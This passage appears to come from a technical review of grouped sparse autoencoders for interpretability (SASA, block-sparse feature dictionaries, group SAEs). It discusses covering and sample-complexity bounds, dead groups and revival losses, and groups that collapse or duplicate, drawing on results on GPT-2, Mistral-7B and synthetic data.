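Michaud and colleagues modeled only flat SAEs, so applying their model to groups is an inference. If b is at least as large as the number of dimensions a manifold spans, one group can reconstruct the whole manifold and a second adds nothing, so the manifold behaves like an on-or-off feature. A dictionary of G groups would then find the G most frequent features, whatever β is for a flat SAE.

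However, every feature takes b columns, including those that need only one. In the simulation above, 100 million columns would make 12.5 million groups of eight, which would find four times as many features as the flat SAE. The same equation puts the break-even point near 580,000 columns, below which the flat SAE finds more features. The main GPT-2 dictionary of Dalili and Mahdavi has 24,576 columns, and the DINOv3 sweep stopped at 160,000, both below that point.

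If real SAEs stop at two columns per dimension, groups never gain a large advantage. A six-dimensional concept would take twelve columns in a flat SAE and six in a group, but an on-or-off concept would take one column in a flat SAE and still six in a group. Dalili and Mahdavi found only a small saving when they compared units in Mistral-7B that respond to the names of months. A published flat SAE had 77 such columns, while SASA had 8 such groups of eight dimensions each, or 64 columns in all. Someone inspecting the SASA dictionary has far fewer units to read, but those units take up almost as many columns.

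The inference also assumes that training never uses a second group for a manifold that one group already covers, but in practice several groups can learn the same plane. It fails, too, when b is too small for one group to cover the manifold, because several groups then have to tile it.

### The covering bound

The growth rate that Dalili and Mahdavi proved for tiling comes from a covering bound. For a feature that fills a patch of a sphere of radius t in m dimensions, with at most k < m active columns and an error of at most ε, its full form is

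$$n \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k},$$

where C depends on m, k and the size of the patch.

The proof compares areas. Any k columns span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band. The band's area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{m-k}$. The n columns give at most about $n^k$ such subspaces, and their bands together must cover the patch. So $n^k(\varepsilon/t)^{m-k}$ is at least some constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

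With m = 8, a relative error of 0.1 and C = 1, the bound falls from 10 million columns when each feature uses one active column (k = 1) to 1,000 for k = 2 and 10 for k = 4.

By the same argument, groups that are too small do worse than a flat SAE, though Dalili and Mahdavi don't draw this conclusion. A flat SAE can combine its columns freely, which gives it $n^k$ subspaces. If only one group of dimension b < m can be active for the feature, G groups provide only G subspaces, and G has to grow as $(t/\varepsilon)^{m-b}$. For m = 8 and b = 4, that is on the order of 10,000 groups. Activating two suitable groups together would reconstruct the feature exactly, but would use another of the k places.

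Dalili and Mahdavi extend their bound to activations that are sums of several features, allowing extra error for noise and interference. The extension requires the total number of active columns across all features to be smaller than the dimension of the one feature under consideration. Their flat SAEs on GPT-2 have between 30 and 240 active columns, so the extension would rarely apply to them directly.

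Dalili and Mahdavi compared group sizes on artificial data in which four of 256 features are present at a time. The same data also show what happens when a TopK SAE with 4,096 columns has too few of them active. The table gives how many columns account for 90% of a feature's reconstruction, and the share of the feature's variance that the SAE explained.

| Feature dimension | Columns, 64 active | Variance explained | Columns, 32 active | Variance explained |
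|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 2.0 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 98.1% | 8.0 | 98.5% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 94.6% | 22.7 | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 92.6% | 646.8 | 47.1% |

With 64 active columns, enough for four 16-dimensional features at once, the SAE used two columns per dimension, as Michaud and colleagues found. With 32, it handled most features as before but failed on the largest, reconstructing less than half of their variance. So although the jump to 647 columns looks like tiling, many of those columns probably belong to other features and only overlap with the largest ones.

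In Dalili and Mahdavi's other synthetic test, the same kind of SAE did tile the circle, even though it had enough active columns, but it had 256 columns for that single circle. Here, two columns per dimension for all 256 features would take more than 4,000 columns if the dimensions are spread evenly, leaving almost none for tiling. Spare columns may therefore matter as much as a tight limit on active ones. Bhalla and colleagues found that raising k helped only up to a point in their own artificial data. TopK SAEs broke manifolds into unrelated pieces at low k, captured them compactly near k = 4, and spread them over redundant columns at higher k.

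### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra columns

Unlike the covering bound, which is about what a dictionary can represent, Dalili and Mahdavi's L1 result is about what the loss favors. In the earlier example of a unit vector halfway between two perpendicular columns, the penalty also shrinks each weight by λ. With the loss $\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i|z_i|$ and λ = 0.1, each column gets a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.71, and the loss is 0.131. Adding a column along the vector, which gets a weight of 0.9, lowers the loss to 0.095.

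In m dimensions, the penalty leaves each coordinate short by λ if every coordinate is larger than λ. A new column with coordinates $c_1, \dots, c_m$, whose signs match those of this leftover error, has a dot product of $\lambda\sum_i|c_i|$ with it. Activating the column lowers the loss if that product exceeds λ, which happens when $\sum_i|c_i|$ is greater than 1. This is true of every unit vector that doesn't lie along one of the axes, so any new direction lowers the loss on some inputs and leaves it unchanged on the rest, where its weight can stay at zero.

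Dalili and Mahdavi also proved a version for fixed-size dictionaries. If an SAE has a complete basis and some duplicates of its columns, turning a duplicate slightly toward the diagonal lowers the loss. The loss therefore favors spreading spare columns over the feature. They caution that this result, like the rest of the L1 argument, does not cover TopK training.

This result seems to conflict with the SAEs that stopped at two columns per dimension, because those had an L1 penalty too. The argument applies at any radius large enough compared with λ, so variation in strength doesn't remove the incentive. But the proof uses the best code for each input, whereas an SAE has to compute its codes with a linear map and a threshold. Suppose a column fires when its dot product with the input exceeds 0.8. It responds to points within 37 degrees of its direction at radius 1, to points within 66 degrees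 at radius 2, and to none at radius 0.5. Such a column can't respond to a fixed arc of the circle when strength varies, which would explain why training settles on a basis.

### Do subspaces need less data?

Collecting training data takes a lot of compute because every activation requires running the language model. On Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that collecting activations took about 25 times as long as SASA's training passes on them. They argue that tiling increases the collection time because each tile needs its own examples, and they compare two bounds.

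For a feature spread evenly over a sphere in m dimensions, the number of samples that suffices to estimate its subspace to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most f, is

$$128\, m^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{2d}{f}\right)\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 .$$

For a tiling with n columns and one active at a time, the number of samples needed for every column to receive at least one, with the same probability of failure, is at least

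$$(n-1)\ln\!\left(\frac{n(1-f)}{f}\right).$$

The covering bound gives $n = (t/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ if we set its unknown constant C to 1. The table uses d = 4,096, a relative error of 0.1 and f = 0.01.

| Dimension m | Samples that suffice for the subspace | Columns in the tiling | Samples the tiling needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 million | 10 | 62 |
| 4 | 2.8 million | 1,000 | 11,500 |
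| 6 | 6.3 million | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 7 | 8.5 million | 1 million | 18 million |
| 8 | 11 million | 10 million | 207 million |

The tiling bound overtakes the subspace bound between dimensions six and seven. The subspace bound gives a sufficient number of samples, which may be far more than necessary, while the tiling bound gives a necessary number, which may be far too few. The bounds therefore prove that tiling needs more data from dimension seven up, but they don't prove that it needs less at lower dimensions.

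The subspace bound is extremely loose. The theorem assumes noiseless samples that lie exactly in the feature's subspace, and two such samples determine a plane unless they are parallel. More generally, m linearly independent samples are enough for m dimensions, so subspaces need less data from dimension two onward, and the crossover in the table reflects only slack in the bound. Real activations require more data because they contain noise and other features, which neither bound accounts for. The theorem also assumes that the samples are already known to contain the right feature, whereas SASA has to learn which activations contain it. Finally, the comparison assumes a flat SAE with one active column per feature, but a flat SAE that learns a basis for the subspace doesn't need data to fill separate tiles.

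Experiments don't yet show that grouping reduces the data needed, either. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with half the tokens and half the columns of two published ReLU SAEs. On Mistral-7B, SASA trained on 500 million tokens had a better CE score than the SAE trained on one billion (95.1% against 94.1%). On GPT-2, SASA trained on 150 million tokens had a worse score than the SAE trained on 300 million (97.1% against 98.0%). Flat SAEs can also be trained on much less data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that 25 to 50 million tokens generally brought reconstruction very close to that of SAEs trained on 500 million.

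Learning the same features takes longer. Ghosh and colleagues compared the columns of smaller runs on Gemma-2-2B with those of the 500-million-token run, counting a match when cosine similarity was above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. For one type of flat SAE, 2% of columns matched at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. However, more data may not be enough. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after one billion tokens, about 64% of features recurred across random seeds at k = 64, but almost none did at k = 256.

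Groups might do better on this measure. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a manifold has many equally good tilings, so different runs can learn different columns for the same concept. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and others in which the unstable columns clustered in subspaces that recurred between runs. If that holds generally, a group dictionary could recover a subspace reliably from fewer tokens than a flat SAE needs to recover individual columns. Testing this would require training group dictionaries on different amounts of data and comparing their subspaces.

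Rare features require more training tokens whether the dictionary is flat or grouped. Both bounds are on the number of samples that contain the feature, so for a feature present in a fraction p of tokens, the number of tokens required is 1/p times the bound. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears 3,000 times in the 300 million tokens of the main GPT-2 run.

Grouping doesn't increase the average number of samples per unit, either. With k of G groups active, the average group is selected on a fraction k/G of tokens. If each group has b columns, a flat SAE of the same size with the same number of active columns uses k × b of its G × b columns on each token, so its average column is active on the same fraction of tokens. In the main GPT-2 run, each unit gets about 1.5 million tokens on average, but a group has to learn six columns from them.

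Adding groups makes the shortage worse. Under the frequency law of Michaud and colleagues, the rarest of G features has a frequency proportional to $G^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of tokens must grow in proportion to $G^{1+\alpha}$ to keep that feature's number of samples constant. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many groups would need a thousand times as many tokens, or 300 billion instead of 300 million.

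## Groups that never fire

A group that gets few or no samples learns slowly or not at all, and the hard gate tends to make this permanent. An unselected group contributes nothing to the output, so the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient on that input. If a group starts with slightly smaller codes than the others, the gate seldom selects it and training seldom improves it, while the selected groups get better at explaining the activations. Once the gate stops selecting the group altogether, the group is dead, and only changes in the other groups, or in an offset that all groups share, can revive it.

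A dead group is a bigger loss than a dead column in a flat SAE. There is no rectifier inside the group, so a single coordinate can't die on its own, and all b columns die together. In the main GPT-2 dictionary of Dalili and Mahdavi, one dead group wastes 9,216 encoder and decoder weights, against 1,536 for one column of a flat SAE. If the same fraction of units dies, both designs waste the same share of their weights. But each dead group could have held a whole concept, whereas a flat SAE that uses twelve columns for a six-dimensional concept can lose one and still represent most of it.

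### Small differences in scale

An idealized calculation with random codes suggests that large groups are more sensitive to a poor start. Suppose every code coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance. As the group size b grows, the average norm of a code grows roughly as √b, but the standard deviation of the norm hardly changes. The ratio of standard deviation to mean therefore falls from 0.76 at b = 1 to 0.18 at b = 16. Because the norms then vary relatively less by chance from input to input, a lasting difference in encoder scale matters more.

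In the table, G = 4,096 and k = 20, so an ordinary group fires on one token in 205. One group's encoder makes its codes 20% too small.

| b | Spread of norms relative to mean | How much less often the weaker group fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 11 times |
| 2 | 0.52 | 20 times |
| 4 | 0.36 | 44 times |
| 8 | 0.25 | 140 times |
| 16 | 0.18 | 830 times |

If the codes are 40% too small, a single direction still fires about once in 370,000 tokens, but a group of 16 fires less than once in a trillion. These rates assume random activations. With real activations, a group that happens to lie along a common concept can produce large codes despite a weak encoder, so the rates apply mainly to the start of training, before groups have aligned with concepts.

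Scale can also drift during training. Doubling a group's encoder and halving its decoder leaves its contribution unchanged but doubles the norm that the gate uses. SASA prevents this by rescaling every decoder column to length one. The vanilla BSF puts an upper limit on the size of each group's decoder matrix, because Fel and colleagues expect that without one the norms would drift and corrupt the selection. A group can still shrink its decoder and enlarge its codes under this limit. The Grassmannian BSF avoids the problem entirely because it has fixed column lengths and a single scale factor, so its gate effectively ranks groups by the angle between the activation and each subspace.

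*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) provides a partial test of ranking by angle, using flat SAEs. It compares scoring columns by cosine similarity with ordinary scoring on Qwen3-8B. Without an auxiliary loss to revive dead columns, the better of its two cosine scores reduced the share of dead columns from 78.3% to 28.1% at layer 27, but only from 82.8% to 72.4% at layer 18. Scale therefore explains some of the deaths, but not many of them at some layers. With the usual auxiliary loss, both kinds of scoring left almost no dead columns.

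### What worked for flat autoencoders

In tests that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-2, up to 90% of the columns died when nothing was done to prevent it. They also cite an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of the 34 million columns were alive.

The first is tied initialization, in which the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each column initially reads the direction it writes. This probably helps because a selected column then contributes usefully from the start. With an unrelated encoder, the column would mostly add noise, and training would reduce its scores until the gate stopped selecting it.

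The second is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It counts a column as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. On each input, it uses the highest-scoring dead columns, typically 512, to reconstruct the residual that the active columns left. The squared error of this reconstruction enters the loss with a weight of about 1/32. This gives dead columns a gradient toward reducing the remaining error and adds about 10% more computation.

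Gao and colleagues used both parts when they trained a dictionary of 16 million columns on GPT-4, and 7% of the columns were dead. Smaller dictionaries can have almost no dead columns. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trains SAEs with 16,384 columns using a loss of this kind, and at most three columns were dead at any recorded checkpoint.

### Activations that cause more deaths

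The same recipe can still fail on other networks. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, got almost no dead columns on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the average activation μ. The score of a column with encoder weights w splits into two parts:

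$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first part is the same for every input, and if μ is long compared with the variation around it, this part largely determines which columns fire. Columns that point away from μ have negative scores on every input, which the ReLU sets to zero. Other columns have positive scores but never fire, because columns that point more closely along μ always score higher.

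Simon and colleagues call the ratio of the two lengths γ and derive the share of columns that lose the TopK competition on every input at the start of training:

$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of columns and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. With n = 8,192 and k = 64, this gives 94% at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the initial death rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

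In the artificial data with γ = 20, the columns that had lost the competition revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the winners' scores shrank. The columns with permanently negative scores took far longer, because they couldn't revive until the SAE's offset had learned μ. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of columns were still dead after two million steps. AuxK can't revive the permanently negative columns directly, since it applies a ReLU too. A much simpler solution is to start the offset at the average activation, which cut the initial share of dead columns on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

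Group dictionaries with signed codes should avoid the slower kind of death, because a group that points away from μ has a code with a large norm and so fires constantly instead of never. But groups still compete to be selected, and if μ is long enough, the same k groups are selected on every input. With G = 4,096 and k = 20, that would leave 99.5% of groups without a signal at first. Nobody has measured this for groups, but it could matter for the BSFs, which are trained on the last layer of DINOv3. Simon and colleagues found DINOv3 to be one of the worst models for dead columns, although they used a middle layer. Fel and colleagues describe rescaling the DINOv3 activations before training but don't mention subtracting their mean.

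### Starting inside the active subspace

Centering doesn't help when activations vary in only a few directions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied this in attention outputs, the vectors that a language model's attention layers add to its residual stream (the running total that passes from layer to layer). Attention outputs used about 60% of the available dimensions by an entropy-based measure, compared with about 90% for residual streams. The conference version of the paper attributes the lower figure for attention outputs to overlap between the subspaces that different attention heads write to.

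A randomly initialized column points partly into directions where the activations hardly vary, so its scores tend to be low. Wang and colleagues therefore start every column inside the active subspace:

1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and find their main directions of variation.
2. Keep the strongest of these, usually 768 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.
3. Project the random decoder columns onto the subspace they span.
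4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder.

With 32,768 columns and 50 active, the subspace start reduced the average number of dead columns from 16,144 to 4, compared with 55 for AuxK. With a million columns, dead columns fell from 87% to below 1%, but only when SparseAdam replaced the standard optimizer, Adam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which become outdated while a column isn't firing. When the column next fires, the update can be so large that the column stops firing again. SparseAdam updates a column's weights and averages only when that column has a gradient. Without SparseAdam, the subspace start left more dead columns than AuxK at the largest sizes but still gave better reconstruction, so some of the columns that AuxK revives evidently contribute little.

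The method gained little on residual streams, where SASA was trained, and it failed when training began with a large k and reduced it gradually. Low dimension also can't be the only reason columns die. With 32,768 columns and 32 active, 45.7% of columns died on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26% at layer 23, although the two layers use almost the same number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues leave the causal mechanism open. Simon and colleagues come closer to a causal test with the genomic model Evo1, in which four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Centering left 73% of columns dead at the start of training, but rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions removed these deaths.

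The same projection would work for the columns of a group, and mixtures can start from clusters of activations for a similar reason. But the death rates that Wang and colleagues report for ordinary TopK SAEs also suggest a risk for groups. In every row below, 0.2% of the columns are active.

| Columns | Active columns | Dead, layer 15 attention output | Dead, layer 15 residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
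| 65,536 | 128 | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.7% | 8.0% |
| 16,384 | 32 | 68.7% | 27.0% |

Dictionaries with fewer active units had more dead ones, even though the average unit fired equally often. Grouping the columns of the first dictionary in pairs would give 32,768 groups with 64 active, and grouping them in fours would give 16,384 groups with 32 active. If groups die as single columns do, grouping moves a dictionary toward the rows of this table with fewer active units and more deaths. But groups may well behave differently, because each has several directions that can capture part of an activation.

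### Reviving groups

SASA and the BSFs both adapt AuxK, but they give the extra training signal to different units.

| | Flat AuxK | SASA | BSFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that reconstruct the residual | 512 dead columns with the highest scores | 384 (GPT-2) or 256 (Mistral-7B) dead coordinates with the highest signed values | the next k groups by norm, dead or not |
| Silence before a unit counts as dead | 10 million tokens | 0.4 million (GPT-2) or 4.1 million (Mistral-7B) | no count |
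| Weight in the loss | 1/32 | 1 | 1/k |

Dalili and Mahdavi rank coordinates one at a time, but in a group dictionary all the coordinates of a group die together. Suppose one dead group has the code (−0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.3, 0.2). The first has a norm of 0.91 and is much closer to being selected than the second, whose norm is 0.36. But if the auxiliary loss uses the top two coordinates, both come from the second group, and the −0.9 ranks last. Rotating the first group's axes by 180 degrees would change its code to (0.9, −0.1) and rank the 0.9 first, although the group would still represent the same thing.

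On GPT-2, the ranking makes no difference when 64 or fewer groups are dead, because all their coordinates fit into the 384 places. When more are dead, a group may get a signal along only some of its axes, and could start firing again using fewer dimensions than it has.

The short waiting period on GPT-2 also risks counting working groups as dead. A group for a concept that appears once in a million tokens would not fire for 0.4 million tokens about two times out of three. The auxiliary loss would then train that group on unrelated residuals.

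SASA's nuclear-norm penalty also makes dead groups harder to revive, because it applies to all G groups, selected or not. A group that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss to counteract the penalty, so its encoder keeps shrinking and it becomes even less likely to be selected. Adam rescales gradients, so even a weak but steady one can move the weights quickly. The auxiliary loss has to overcome this shrinkage. The penalty would also undo the benefit of SparseAdam, because it gives every group a gradient at every step. These effects follow from the form of the loss, and their size in practice is unknown.

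The BSFs rank whole groups by norm, as the gate does. On each input, the k groups just below the cutoff reconstruct what the selected groups missed. This helps groups that narrowly miss the cutoff, but groups far down the ranking still get no training signal. In the random-code calculation above, a 16-dimensional group whose codes are 20% too small would get a signal on one token in 45,000 instead of one in 170,000.

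The earlier example with three groups shows another weakness. The gate kept group 1 and left the residual (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2). Group 3 had the second-largest norm, so the auxiliary loss trains it on this residual, which should reduce its overlap with group 1. Group 2 could already reconstruct the whole residual, but it ranked last and gets no training signal. Ranking only the dead groups, each as a whole and by norm, would reach groups far below the cutoff without depending on their axes, but neither paper describes trying this.

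Fel and colleagues rely more on initialization. The vanilla BSF's encoder starts as the transpose of its decoder, scaled so that the codes have about the right size, and they report that this removes most dead groups even without an auxiliary loss. The common scale can't affect which groups are selected at first, because it multiplies every norm equally. It could still help by giving the first reconstructions, and so the first updates, a sensible size. In flat SAEs, Gao and colleagues found that when the encoder started as the decoder's transpose, scaling it made no difference.

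### Selecting across a batch

On Mistral-7B, SASA selects groups across a whole batch during training, as SMixAE does with its experts. With k = 10 and 4,096 tokens per batch, it keeps the 40,960 largest norms, so a group that ranks just outside the top ten on a token where many groups have large norms can still fire. After training, SASA applies a fixed threshold to the norm instead, so that the result for one token doesn't depend on the others in its batch. The BSFs select groups separately for each input, and Fel and colleagues leave batch selection to future work.

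Batch selection may not prevent units from dying when few are active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests flat SAEs on artificial data, reports that the number of dead columns increased at 15 active columns per input, despite an auxiliary loss. The increase occurred with plain batch selection and was larger with Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. Many of these columns fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which the paper interprets as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. SASA's ten groups on Mistral-7B are fewer than these 15 columns, though they contain 80 coordinates.

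Dalili and Mahdavi give no dead-group rate with their main results or training settings, and Fel and colleagues don't say how many groups were dead before or after they changed the initialization. Fel and colleagues must have the data, because their description-length calculation uses the firing rate of every group in all 288 runs. Dead groups could affect the choice of b, because the calculation includes the storage of every group, even dead ones. If large groups die more often, part of the advantage it gives small groups would reflect failed training rather than the dimension of the concepts.

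## Groups that collapse, duplicate or stay wrongly assigned

A group that fires regularly can still learn the wrong thing. Its columns may all point the same way, several groups may learn the same concept, or one group may hold columns that belong to different concepts. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann (2025) describe all three problems in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*. They wanted an SAE that would find features like the weekday circle directly, whereas earlier work had to cluster the columns of a finished SAE. After three months they had little that satisfied them, and the results they published were mostly negative.

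The artificial data contained 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. Each circle consists of the points u cos θ + v sin θ, where u and v are random unit vectors. The circles are really slight ellipses, because u and v are not exactly perpendicular. Each circle has a 1-in-100 chance of appearing in an activation, so an activation is the sum of about 16 random points, each on a different circle.

They first trained two flat ReLU SAEs, one with 12,800 columns (8 per circle) and one with 25,600 (16 per circle). Both found the planes of the circles but explained only about half the variance. Four non-negative columns are enough for a plane, but the larger SAE had about twice as many columns per plane as the smaller one, so the extra columns went into tiling. The researchers hoped that grouping the columns would stop this.

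### Copies of one vector

The group version put the columns in pairs (b = 2), kept the ReLU and used the group-lasso penalty. The two columns of a pair ended up in the plane of the same circle, but they were copies of each other.

The penalty rewards this. Suppose a group has to contribute a vector of length a along some direction. If one of its columns points that way, the code is (a, 0) and its norm is a. If both columns point that way, they can share the work, and the norm becomes

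$$\left\|\left(\tfrac{a}{2}, \tfrac{a}{2}\right)\right\| = \sqrt{\tfrac{a^2}{4} + \tfrac{a^2}{4}} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71\,a .$$

Splitting an activation a equally between two copies of the same direction in a group leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the group's L2 norm penalty by 29%. With b copies, the norm falls to a/√b. An L1 penalty would stay the same, because a/2 + a/2 is still a.

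If a group's columns are copies of each other, they can represent only one direction, which increases the reconstruction error on the rest of the circle. This matters less when there are enough groups for each to cover a short arc. For a point of length 1 halfway between a group's two columns, the norm of the coefficients needed to reconstruct it is 1.00 if the columns are 90 degrees apart, 0.82 at 60 degrees and 0.71 when they coincide. The shorter the arc a group has to cover, the more the loss favors moving its columns together.

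Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann stopped the two columns in each group from becoming copies of each other by adding their dot product to the loss whenever it was positive. The dot product is 1 for copies and 0 for perpendicular columns, and adding it to the loss made the columns of each group perpendicular.

The same reduction in penalty can be useful when the members of a group are inputs instead of columns. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) pairs each image with its caption, or each piece of music with its description. Ordinary SAEs tend to learn one set of columns for images and another for text. The added penalty for each column is $\sqrt{z^2 + w^2}$, where z and w are its scores on the two members of a pair. If both members use the same column at strength a, the penalty is 1.41a, compared with 2a if they use separate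 columns. On embeddings from the image and text model SigLIP2, this penalty raised the number of columns that fired for both kinds of input from 3,206 to 6,584 out of 12,288, and reduced the number that fired for neither from 5,258 to 2,278. The autoencoder doesn't group its columns, so they can't collapse within a group.

### Several groups on one plane

Even with perpendicular columns, several groups learned the same plane, just as several columns had in the flat SAE. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann never really solved this problem.

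The ReLU is a likely explanation. It makes the codes non-negative, so a group with two perpendicular columns covers only a quarter of the circle. Two groups can reconstruct the whole circle if one holds the positive ends of the two axes and the other holds the negative ends. But both groups have to fire on half of the circle, which raises the average penalty to 1.14 for points of length 1. If each quarter has its own group, only one group fires at a time and the penalty is 1.00. The loss is therefore lower with four groups per plane than with two. A fifth group doesn't change the penalty, so nothing removes it once it is there.

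### Shuffled columns

In another synthetic test, the researchers shuffled the learned vectors and resumed training, but the SAE couldn't rearrange them into the correct groups. They think the loss is lower when vectors that belong together share a group, but that it doesn't push separated vectors toward each other.

For example, suppose two circles lie in perpendicular planes, one with axes a₁ and a₂ and the other with axes b₁ and b₂. For simplicity, the codes can be positive or negative. If the axes are shuffled so that one group holds a₁ and b₁ and the other holds a₂ and b₂, the dictionary can still reconstruct both circles exactly. But almost every point now needs both groups, so the average penalty rises from 1.00 to 1.27.

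To repair this, b₁ and a₂ have to trade places. They can do so without any loss of reconstruction if they turn together, staying perpendicular, until each lies along the other's old axis. The average penalty for inputs that contain one of the circles changes as follows:

| Rotation | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0° (shuffled) | 1.27 |
| 30° | 1.32 |
| 45° | 1.31 |
| 60° | 1.25 |
| 90° (correct) | 1.00 |

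The penalty rises before it falls. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it turns the columns back toward the shuffled position.

### Results on GPT-2

On GPT-2 layer 7 activations, the group SAE reconstructed slightly better than a ReLU SAE at the same sparsity, measured by both explained variance and the effect on next-token prediction. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann weren't sure this was a good sign. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason for doubt, since three of the four SAE architectures it tested on artificial data explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

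In many groups, the two columns tended to fire on the same tokens. They could have been describing one concept together, but two copies of a single vector would also fire together. Some of the planes were interpretable, but the researchers saw little interesting structure inside them and thought that clustering an ordinary SAE might well have found the same planes.

They also checked the circles of weekdays and months. For months, they collected activations from sentences ending in a month name and kept the 25 columns that responded most. The reconstruction from these columns contained a circle, but so did the one from a normal SAE. Columns of the normal SAE pointed at individual months, while many of the grouped columns fired on several neighboring months, which suggests the grouped columns had learned more of the plane. About half of the 25 shared a group with another of the 25, so the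 25 came from roughly 19 groups. A single group of two could have held the whole circle if its codes had been signed.

Replacing the penalty with TopK eliminated the small gain in explained variance, and this version seemed to work especially badly. A gated version, which separately determines whether a column fires and how strongly, showed no gain either. The researchers didn't pursue these versions much further.

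In hindsight, they also doubted whether a dictionary is the right tool. A dictionary with one column per vocabulary item reconstructs a model's token embeddings perfectly with a single active column. But those embeddings probably contain many more multi-dimensional structures than there are tokens, since each token can take part in several. A dictionary with one group per structure could then be larger than the flat dictionary it replaces. It is also unclear how to tell a multi-dimensional feature from a few one-dimensional features that often occur together.

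### Learning which columns belong together

Fixed groups must also all be the same size, and each column can belong to only one group. The weekday columns, for example, form a circle in one plane but also vary along other directions. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann therefore considered letting the SAE learn its own groups.

The simplest idea was to regroup the columns periodically by how much their firing overlapped, but they never tried it. Brinkmann suggested treating any unbroken run of neighboring active columns as a group. Engels recalls that he tried this without promising results.

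Engels favored giving every column a position in a space of one or two dimensions, so that nearby columns count as a group. He tested the idea without an SAE, on a table of 100 items. Training pulled items that appeared together to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed all others at least 1 apart. When only one group appeared at a time, training grouped the items correctly.

The method worked less well when each pair of items appeared independently with a probability of 0.1. Partners still ended up next to each other, but the pairs as a whole formed a ring, because training also pulled together pairs that appeared at the same time by chance. With 50 pairs, about five appear at once, so training pulls each item that appears toward its partner and about ten unrelated items. Partners stay close because they always appear together, while any other item is present only a tenth of the time. But the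 positions no longer separate the groups cleanly. Activations that are sums of many features always have such chance co-occurrences.

### When one group is the best solution

Group sparsity does not inevitably produce duplicate groups. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that with SASA's nuclear-norm penalty and at most one active group per input, the best solution for an isolated, noiseless feature uses a single group.

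A circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.2 shows why the loss favors a single group. The mean square along each axis is 0.5, so the best single group reconstructs both axes with strength 0.8. Its reconstruction error is 0.04 and its penalty is 0.32, for a total loss of 0.36.

Now suppose two groups divide the circle, with one receiving the points nearer the horizontal axis and the other receiving those nearer the vertical. Averaged over all inputs, the points sent to a group contribute a mean square of 0.41 along its own axis and 0.09 along the other. The loss is lowest when each group keeps only its own axis, with strength 0.76, which gives a total loss of 0.53. This result depends on the penalty, because without it two groups that each span the whole plane would reconstruct the circle as well as one group does.

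However, training may not reduce the loss from 0.53 to 0.36. If one of the two groups starts to pass on its weaker axis, the error falls by 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 per unit of strength, while the penalty rises by 0.2. The first step toward the better solution therefore increases the loss. By this calculation, gradient descent can get stuck with a split circle even under the theorem's assumptions.

In practice, SASA's training didn't get stuck on simple examples. Dalili and Mahdavi trained it with 64 groups of four columns on the same synthetic circle that a TopK SAE tiled. One group responded across the whole circle, and the same happened with a sphere and a helix.

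Sums of features are harder because the gate has to pick out several correct groups from one activation. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a classical guarantee for this problem, which applies when the dictionary is already known and the columns of each group are perpendicular unit vectors. If μ is the largest cosine between vectors in two different groups, a step-by-step search finds the right groups whenever

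$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

For k = 20, as in their main GPT-2 run, μ must be below 0.026. But two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically contain vectors with a cosine of about 0.15, and at that value the condition would allow only three active groups. Selection can still succeed when the condition fails, because the condition covers the worst case. However, it applies to a search that checks the remaining error after every choice, whereas SASA chooses all its groups in one pass. Dalili and Mahdavi leave extending their theorem to sums for future work.

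A hard gate can also remove the training signal that would correct a wrong grouping. In the example with the two shuffled circles, most points need two groups instead of one. If k is large enough to include both, the reconstruction is perfect, and without a norm penalty the loss is no lower for the correct groups. The wrong grouping raises the loss only when the extra group takes the place of another feature.

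### A proof that starts near the answer

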